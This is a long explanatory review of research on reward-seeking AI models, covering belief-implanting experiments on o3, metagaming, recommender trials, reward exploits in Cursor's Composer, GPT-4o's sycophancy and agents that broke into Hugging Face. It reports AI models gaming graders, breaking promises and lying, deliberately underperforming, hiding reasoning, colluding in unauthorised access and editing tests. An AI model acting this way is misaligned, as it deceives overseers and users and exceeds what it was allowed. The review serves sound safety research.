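### Why good behaviour is not enough

Developers often correct a mistaken goal by adding cases where pursuing it earns less than pursuing the intended one, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. This doesn't work for reward-seeking. For example, if a grader marks 990 of 1,000 tasks as the developers intend and gets the other 10 wrong, an aligned model, which always does what the developers intend, earns 990 points, and a skilled reward-seeker earns 1,000. Adding another thousand correctly marked tasks gives both models another thousand points, and fixing the grader's 10 errors only makes their scores equal. As long as a reward-seeker predicts its grader correctly, it never scores lower than the aligned model.

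*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a short account of a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

A model's stated reasoning is an unreliable measure, however. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The models must have taken some of those actions without mentioning the grader. Models can also recognise a test when the prompt states the grader's preference. GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote the code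 the user would prefer. A model might do this because it sides with users, or because it believes the real grader rewards siding with users.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed models' beliefs through training instead of the prompt. They used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and other documents written as though some claim were true. One copy learns that the grader prefers one way of writing code, and a second copy learns that the grader prefers the opposite. The researchers then give both copies the same tasks. If the copies write different code, their beliefs about the grader may be the cause.

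An early version of the method failed because the documents described only one authority. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support obeying the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns of a grader's preference could similarly infer that users share it, and follow it for the users' sake. The researchers call this kind of inference belief transfer.

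The final version gives two authorities opposing preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants one style and users want the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. A model that serves users should now move away from the grader's preference. The researchers compare the grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law that serves as a control. Each is assigned preferences on three Python style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better.

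About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (word fragments), described each authority's preference, and every copy of the model trained on two such sets of equal size. The documents described what authorities wanted and never how AI models behaved. This avoids a problem with an earlier Anthropic experiment, which trained models on documents describing Claude as driven to maximise reward. A model trained on such documents might simply imitate the character they describe.

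Let R(G wants f) be the share of programs that use style f when the grader wants it and the rival authority doesn't, and let R(G rejects f) be the share when their preferences are swapped. The main measure is the log-odds gap:

gap = logit R(G wants f) − logit R(G rejects f), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Using log-odds avoids understating changes in styles that a model almost always or almost never uses. Rises from 50% to 59% and from 1% to 10% are both nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 (a log-odds gap of 0.36) and the second by 11 (a gap of 2.4).

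### Checks on models with known targets

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the target of all three. For the version trained to please the grader, the researchers compared a copy in which the grader wanted a certain style and users didn't with a copy in which those preferences were reversed. The two copies' use of that style differed by 81 percentage points.

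The method was less successful with the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and separate checks showed that the training to please users had worked least well. They also found that this training had moved the model towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for determining which authority a single model follows.

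They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, using reinforcement learning to teach them to pass coding tests by editing the test files. For one style on short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. This matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

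The models also changed their quotation marks to suit the grader. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain this, because the invented documents never mentioned editing test files. Training on one way of cheating seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general. The evidence for Kimi is weaker, because its gap remained small and did not clearly favour the grader on every set of tasks.

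### The o3 checkpoints

The main results come from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and made 36 copies of each with different implanted beliefs. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other three authorities. The gaps among those three, such as between users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the increase does not look like a general rise in how readily the model acts on new beliefs about authorities. The increase was clearest on short programming tasks and uneven on others, including realistic programming exercises.

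The choice of quotation marks has no moral importance, so the researchers also implanted beliefs about honesty. They taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and they taught the other copy the reverse. In the test, the agent needs administrator rights to use an editing tool, and it gets them only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool, a promise it must break to finish the task.

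| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed in the copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty. That copy also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished, so even when it behaved well, it was following the grader's preference over the leadership's. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises less often, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies separates this general effect from the effect of the grader's preference.

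In a second test, the agent had to either falsify reports to a regulator or face bad consequences. Again, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

### How far the result extends

The transcripts suggest that not every choice was a decision to override the developers. In one of the selected transcripts about promises, the late checkpoint recalled both the leadership's demand for honesty and the tests the grader would run, then lied to finish the task. In another about coding style, it recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. A model that recalls only the grader's preference may follow it without having chosen the grader over the leadership.

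Højmark and colleagues examined whether the gap grew because later checkpoints had learned the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and so had more chances to remember them. They concluded that neither explains the increase. If one set of documents was more believable than the other, that could affect the size of the gap, but it would not explain why the same documents produced a larger gap later in training.

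The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking still comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Models often failed to use their implanted beliefs in complex settings, even when they could state them when asked directly. A small gap may therefore mean either that a model isn't reward-seeking or that the beliefs never affected its work. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. More capable models might also recognise that someone had changed their beliefs.

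A reader commenting on the study by Højmark and colleagues questions what the result implies for released models. The reader expects safety training would have strengthened the leadership's influence, and notes that a strict company policy on quotation marks is an odd thing for a model to obey. The honesty test avoids the problem of oddness, since a demand for honesty is not odd. The objection about safety training remains, because Højmark and colleagues did not measure the released o3 in this way.

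The result is also weaker evidence against Turner's argument than it first appears. The late checkpoint acted on what it believed would be rewarded, so in this setting reward did more than shape its habits. But the model never had to choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. A model that treated the grader as the best guide to what counts as success could have produced the same gap.

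### Reasoning about tests during training

OpenAI had published a related study of the same training run in March 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model might reason about whether a hidden test will run after it submits its code. Metagaming is neither necessary nor sufficient for reward-seeking. A model can reason about a grader and then ignore it, and a reward-seeking model need not reason about anything outside the task when the prompt describes the grader.

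During a training run that included no alignment training, the share of o3's answers in alignment tests that mentioned it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never mentioned this possibility in tests of engineering skill, but the broader category of metagaming increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose steadily in a task where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

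The increase depended on incentives. In one task, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, and its awareness of being tested rose over the run. This awareness did not rise when a low score would prevent deployment instead. The model seems to have reasoned more about the test when answering well conflicted with being deployed.

Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across all training tasks throughout this part of the run, so it can't easily explain the rise in metagaming. Thinking about hidden tests can also help a programmer write correct code, so training could reinforce it on tasks where the grader rewards what the developers want. This fits the point that developers can't infer a model's motive from its good behaviour. If they watch only for successful cheating, they could also miss a growing tendency to reason about the grader.

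Later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects. OpenAI compared the last checkpoint of the run with the released o3 in the three tasks below.

| Task | Answers with metagaming | Answers with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Answer questions although a high score prevents deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
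| Report log values that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent success in the third row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to report honestly for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which, and they warn that training directly against visible metagaming could teach a model to hide it. In the second row, the released model deliberately underperformed in more than a tenth of cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences for its deployment, but a model could also take the warning about high scores as a hint that its developers wanted a low score.

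The terms in a model's visible reasoning can be hard to interpret. During the run, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these only by reading many transcripts. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use of OpenAI's products. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These rates come from different models, and they may be too low because reviewers saw only the cases that automatic filters selected.

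A model may reason about grading without writing that reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 results don't explain why reward-seeking would grow. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a simplified mathematical model, suggests that the variety of training tasks is important. On any one task, a language model either reasons about reward, with probability p, or relies on habits specific to that task. If S is its average reward when it reasons about reward and L is its average reward when it doesn't, its expected reward is

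pS + (1 − p)L.

S − L is the "skill gap". Training raises p when the gap is positive, but slowly if p is small, because the model rarely tries the strategy. In the post, p is the output of a sigmoid function, so the slope of expected reward with respect to the sigmoid's input is p(1 − p)(S − L). With a gap of 0.4, the slope is about 0.0004 when p is 0.001, and 0.036 when p is 0.1.

Meanwhile, the model's ordinary habits for doing the task also improve. Both strategies can eventually earn full reward, so once the habits are good enough, the gap in reward closes and p stops rising. On a single task, a rare tendency to reason about reward usually won't become common before then. It can if its initial advantage is large and the habits improve slowly, or if the skill of reasoning about reward improves especially fast.

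Training on many different tasks changes the outcome if reasoning about reward carries over between tasks and habits do not. In the extreme case, 100 tasks all strengthen the same tendency to seek reward, so p starts rising 100 times as fast, while each habit improves no faster than before. The initial slope goes from 0.0004 to 0.04, about the slope for a model with a p of 0.1 trained on one task. The post calls the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins the "critical diversity". The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity. In simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, plotting critical diversity against the starting probability on logarithmic scales gave roughly a straight line.

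This prediction depends on assumptions about what carries over between tasks. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, one reader points out that arithmetic also carries over but isn't reward-seeking, and that the model leaves out how hard each skill is to learn. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about reward never helps a reward-seeker. It proposes testing its theoretical model by training small language models on different numbers of task types. The o3 study is not such a test, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with more or less varied tasks.

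*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* presents a second simplified model, in which the starting point affects the outcome of training. Strategies that an agent happens to try early can gain more and more influence, even if other strategies would have earned as much reward. Two developers using the same reward might therefore end up with models that have different motives.

### From knowing the grader to changing what it sees

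A model that tracks its grader could adjust its work to suit the grader, or it could alter the grader itself. The style and honesty tests measured only the first behaviour. For example, o3 switched its quotation marks but did not change the scoring process.

Whether a reward-seeker would interfere with its scoring depends partly on how much reward it can earn honestly. Suppose interfering earns full reward with probability q and nothing otherwise, while honest work earns an average share h of full reward. A model that cares only about its reward on the current episode should interfere when q is greater than h. If honest work earns 90% of full reward, to use an invented figure, interference must succeed more than 90% of the time to be worthwhile. If the task is impossible and honest work earns nothing, any chance of success is enough. A model that wants to be deployed would also consider the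 risk that developers notice. A reward-seeker might therefore behave well on most tasks and cheat on a few, so a low overall rate of cheating reveals little about its motives.

Models already try to learn about their graders. In some tests, o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the final tests. OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying mainly to learn how they were scored. Reading a grader can be a step towards satisfying it or towards tampering with it, so we can't tell from these cases which the models intended.

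According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up some of its score to avoid being caught fits a model that wanted its work to pass inspection better than one that wanted the highest possible score regardless of what happened next.

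Research on Claude Fable 5 provides stronger evidence that an internal representation of the grader can affect behaviour. Anthropic found that the model internally distinguished training tasks that were easier to exploit from those that were harder to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the representation helped the model earn reward, but not whether the reward came from legitimate work or from interfering with the grader.

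Reinforcement learning rewarded the two models from Redwood Research for editing the tests that scored them, and both became more responsive to graders. The experiment shows that tampering can lead to reward-seeking, but it doesn't show the reverse. The models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* very rarely went on from milder gaming to editing their own reward code. Cheating can also spread when agents copy each other's work, so an agent that edits a test file may not be pursuing reward.

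Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that the most immediate harm will come from models that never tamper with the grader. These models would do good work only where someone can check it, and might produce safety research that looks sound but isn't. The essay predicts that models will seize control of their own scoring only when they are capable enough for this to be the most reliable way to achieve their goals. It presents this as speculation.

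No experiment has yet tested whether a model would change the people who score it because of what it believes about how it is scored. The simulated therapy chatbots that encouraged harmful habits learned to win approval, but the researchers did not vary the chatbots' beliefs about how they were graded. Contrastive document training could vary those beliefs. One copy of a recommender built on a language model would learn that its grader counts satisfaction among all its original users. Another would learn that the grader counts only the users who remain. Both would learn that the developers want to keep all the users. If the second copy drove away more of the users who were hard to please, that would be evidence that it was changing its audience to raise its score.

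## Field studies and company reports from deployed systems

In the recommender simulations, experimenters decided how users would respond, whereas randomised trials on real platforms measure the response. Several large trials have appeared since 2025, and they show that feeds can change people's behaviour considerably but their beliefs only a little. Companies have also published accounts of language models that exploited a reward based on customers' reactions or tried to trick an automatic scorer. These accounts are more informative about how a model's actions affect its own score, but each describes a single case.

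### How feeds change their users

The clearest shift in opinions was on X. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of questions about policy and current news. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch did not change their party loyalty or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's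 feelings towards their own party and the other one.

Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who switched to the chronological feed had much the same opinions as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had influenced which accounts people followed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and posts from those accounts would also appear in a chronological feed. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

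This asymmetry limits what a well-known null result can show. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. If an algorithmic feed's influence persists through the accounts people follow, switching it off reveals little about its initial effect.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the ranking instead of removing it. They used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants received either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation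 by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

Most other outcomes did not change, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party and support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same rankings might have larger effects if they also applied on phones. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a shorter experiment on X that changed how many hostile political posts people saw over a week. Seeing more of them made participants colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them warmer.

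In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube and detected no polarising effect from more partisan recommendations. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and the researchers cautioned in an earlier version of the work that academic experiments cannot detect very small effects.

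The largest of these trials, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), ran on an Indian platform similar to TikTok with about 200 million users, which Kalra calls TipTop to keep its identity private. From February to December 2023, TipTop gave about 2 million users randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones, with another 6 million users as a control group. Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-language users from the two groups. In the first month, users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer toxic posts, which an automatic classifier identified by their abusive language. But they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. A survey found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out changes of about five percentage points.

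Random feeds also changed TipTop's audience. The users who had seen the most toxic content before the trial reduced their use the most, were more likely to leave, and reported spending more time on other apps. The invented recommender raised its accuracy by losing the users it could not predict. TipTop was not trying to do this, but the trial confirms that a platform's choice of ranking affects which users remain in the data used for scoring.

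A recommender can also defeat the purpose of a change by learning from users' responses. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 controls. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

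They argue that the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than those users wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data that could reveal the mistake. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then promoted related videos. The extra ranking score stopped applying once a user had received one reminder, so the reminder itself is unlikely to account for weeks of additional use.

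### Why an effect on users does not reveal an incentive

These trials compare one feed with another, so they can show how a feed affected people but not whether the system gained anything by changing them. A recommender that shows people whatever they are most likely to click can change them even if it gains nothing from the change. To isolate the incentive, a trial would need a second recommender that cannot benefit from changing people, as in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, and none of these trials included one.

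On X, the algorithm strongly favoured popular posts. The posts it showed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 for those in the chronological feed, and conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear. If conservative activists wrote posts that attracted many reactions, an algorithm that only predicted reactions would promote them, and the change in opinions would be a side effect. Alternatively, the company might have chosen settings that favoured those activists' posts, and Gauthier and colleagues note that their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations.

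A crude measure of success could also explain why a feed shows people things they object to. A study of X found that its algorithm favours posts that conflict with users' own values. The study covered 715 American users, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). The researchers suspect that people argue with posts they dislike (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). If the algorithm treats an angry reply to a post as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts like it. This would be specification gaming, but it would not require any change in the user.

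Stray and colleagues found evidence against the popular theory that X divides people because division keeps them on the site. If that were true, a less divisive ranking should have reduced the time people spent on X. Time there instead rose by 0.32 minutes a day, although it fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. X's normal ranking was therefore not maximising these users' time on desktop computers, but it may have been maximising something else, such as replies or advertising revenue.

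In the case of the sleep reminders, if Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender became better at serving tastes people already had. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, most of its gain came from learning rather than steering. The outcome was still the opposite of what the campaign's designers wanted, so a harmful change in behaviour does not prove that a system has changed anyone's preferences.

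Null results on attitudes do not rule out an incentive either. A recommender's score depends on what users do, so its score can rise if it changes whom they follow, how long they stay or which of them leave, even if their opinions stay the same. Trials that assign feeds to individuals can also miss effects on the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that posters learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. A control group would experience that change too, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

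### Composer and the failures that disappeared

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding model Composer on customers' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so each version trains almost entirely on data that it produced itself. Williams and colleagues built the same loop with simulated users.

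Cursor's model Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

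To illustrate how much a model could gain this way, suppose it faces 60 easy tasks with a mean reward of 0.8 and 40 hard tasks with a mean reward of −0.6. The table compares four outcomes for the hard tasks.

| What happens on the hard tasks | Tasks recorded | Total reward | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model attempts them | 100 | 48 − 24 = 24 | 0.24 |
| It breaks the calls, and the developer discards them | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
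| It breaks the calls, and each one costs 1 point | 100 | 48 − 40 = 8 | 0.08 |
| It breaks the calls, and each one costs 0.5 points | 100 | 48 − 20 = 28 | 0.28 |

The mean rises from 0.24 to 0.80 because the hard tasks are no longer recorded, although the model has not improved. If each success earns 1 point and each failure loses 1, these averages imply that the model used to solve 54 easy tasks and 8 hard ones. With broken calls it solves only the 54 easy ones, so customers are worse off despite the higher score.

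The last two rows show that the size of the penalty matters. An honest attempt at a hard task earns −0.6 on average, so the penalty for a broken call must be more than 0.6 points to make it the worse choice. With a penalty of 0.5, every failure would be back in the record, but the model would still score higher by breaking its calls.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but they do not explain how the habit spread when training never used examples of it. Punishing the alternatives probably made the discarded action more likely, though this is an inference. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Because the probabilities of all the things a model might do must add up to 1, lowering some must raise others.

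Suppose that, on a hard task, a model makes a genuine attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most genuine attempts fail, and each round of training halves the weight of genuine attempts relative to broken calls. The share of broken calls then rises from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and, after five rounds, 63%, even though no broken call is rewarded.

This mechanism would also explain why the habit appeared mainly on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Many training algorithms compare each reward with a reference level, such as the average reward, and make actions more likely if they score above it and less likely if they score below it. Discarding an example has the same effect on the policy as giving it a reward equal to the reference. If the reference is 0.24, attempts at easy tasks usually score above it, so they become more common and broken calls become rarer. Attempts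 at hard tasks usually score below it, so broken calls replace them. To learn this pattern, the model needs only some ability to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, not a plan to avoid punishment. Using a separate reference for hard tasks, close to their usual reward of −0.6, would largely remove the pressure towards broken calls.

Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to customers' code. In its second exploit, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it could not simply penalise questions. A reward can instead favour questions only when an edit is risky enough. For example, if a good edit earned 1 point, a bad one lost 1 and a question earned 0, asking would earn more on average than editing only when the edit was more likely to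 be bad than good. A quirk in Cursor's reward prevented the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and the model's rate of editing fell steeply. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

The first exploit, making broken calls, removed failures from the training data, just as the invented recommender removed its hard-to-predict users from its audience. The second, asking questions, kept the conversation in the data but avoided the part of the reward that could go negative, so restoring the discarded examples would not have stopped it.

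Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real customers use the model, because no one in a simulated test can object. They treat each attempted exploit as a bug report. Customers provide this check only if their objections can affect the reward. While Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool calls, a customer annoyed by one could not lower Composer's score for it.

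Similar caution applies to the improvements Cursor reports for Composer 1.5. In a test on users, the model's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A model that avoids risky edits could raise the persistence rate without writing better code. The drop in dissatisfied replies is more reassuring, since users would probably complain if a model kept asking questions instead of working, but Jackson and colleagues do not report how much each type of behaviour contributed to these results.

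### GPT-4o and user ratings

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt to limit it. The next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

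In that account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, it identified a specific change, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding high ratings can also reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the ratings alone, so their exact contribution is unknown.

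The update's results on OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had added to training. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a model that learns to agree from those ratings will also tend to do well in the trial. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot had learned to win approval by encouraging harmful habits. The GPT-4o episode shows that ratings from real users can push a widely used model in a similar direction, though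 OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o targeted susceptible people.

The episode also provides no evidence that GPT-4o raised its ratings by changing its users, who may already have liked flattery. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should reduce the reward for answers that please people briefly but disappoint them later. But as Carroll and colleagues showed, an objective with a longer horizon can also reward a system for gradually influencing what people want.

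### Agents that investigated their scorer

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of cybersecurity skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

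Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. They had already found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. Stolen answers would not have helped them pass such a check. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer judged an attempt.

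The incident fits the earlier calculation, in which a reward-seeking agent has the strongest reason to interfere with its scoring when its task is impossible. When agents showed interest in altering their own records, their written reasoning in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw was about deceiving the automatic scorer and never about deceiving people.

But wanting a high score on their own tasks does not explain everything the agents did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason to do this unless it was already bound to fail its task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined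 because they thought the research would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

These conclusions about motives are based largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and in messages to one another, and the tests of o3 showed that such reasoning can be incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

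The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it cannot show how the agents came to focus on the scorer. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations that would try to trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. Without that work, it is unclear whether training had rewarded similar cheating or had produced a more general habit of working out what a scorer rewards.

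### Cheating rates across models

Case reports show that a behaviour can happen outside an experiment designed to produce it, but not how often it happens. Companies choose which of the cases they notice to publish, and calculating a rate also requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, and most never joined the shared discussion. Of the 533 agents active in that discussion during the attack, however, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Participation was therefore rare among all the agents launched but very common among those that encountered others already attacking.

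Tests that give many models the same tasks come closer to measuring a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating when it tested models' cybersecurity skills. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or broke an explicit rule, and no prompt specifically told it to cheat. All five leading models cheated at least once, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its cheating rates as minimums because it used another AI model to find the cheating, and that model may have missed some cases.

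The newest models may cheat less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report in which the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Cheating rates in such tests may differ from those in ordinary use, where tasks, instructions and opportunities are different. The benchmarks that Roth and colleagues compared gave very different rates for the same models. A model may also have a low rate because it recognises tests and behaves better in them. A rate can't identify a model's goal either, because a reward-seeker may rarely cheat if its grader usually rewards honest work, while another model may cheat often just by repeating a trick it learned in training.

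## Experiments on removing the incentive

Developers usually fix gaming one trick at a time, as Cursor did when it began counting Composer's broken tool calls as failures. This works only for tricks that somebody notices, so researchers have also tried to change training to remove the advantage of unnoticed tricks. Some remedies close the route from the agent's actions to its score, while others leave it open but give no credit for using it. A third kind lets the agent use the route and earn the credit, but tries to stop the habit from spreading to other situations.

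### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A myopic learner has no reason to prepare a later gain, but it also does badly at tasks that need preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get the missing foresight from an overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Whereas ordinary RL favours actions that lead to the most reward over the whole episode, MONA looks only at the current step and maximises

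reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful action a will be later, made without seeing what actually follows. The method targets hacks that need at least two steps, neither of which would pay off alone. In a causal diagram, the agent still has an incentive to influence the current step's reward and approval, but none to influence any later state or reward.

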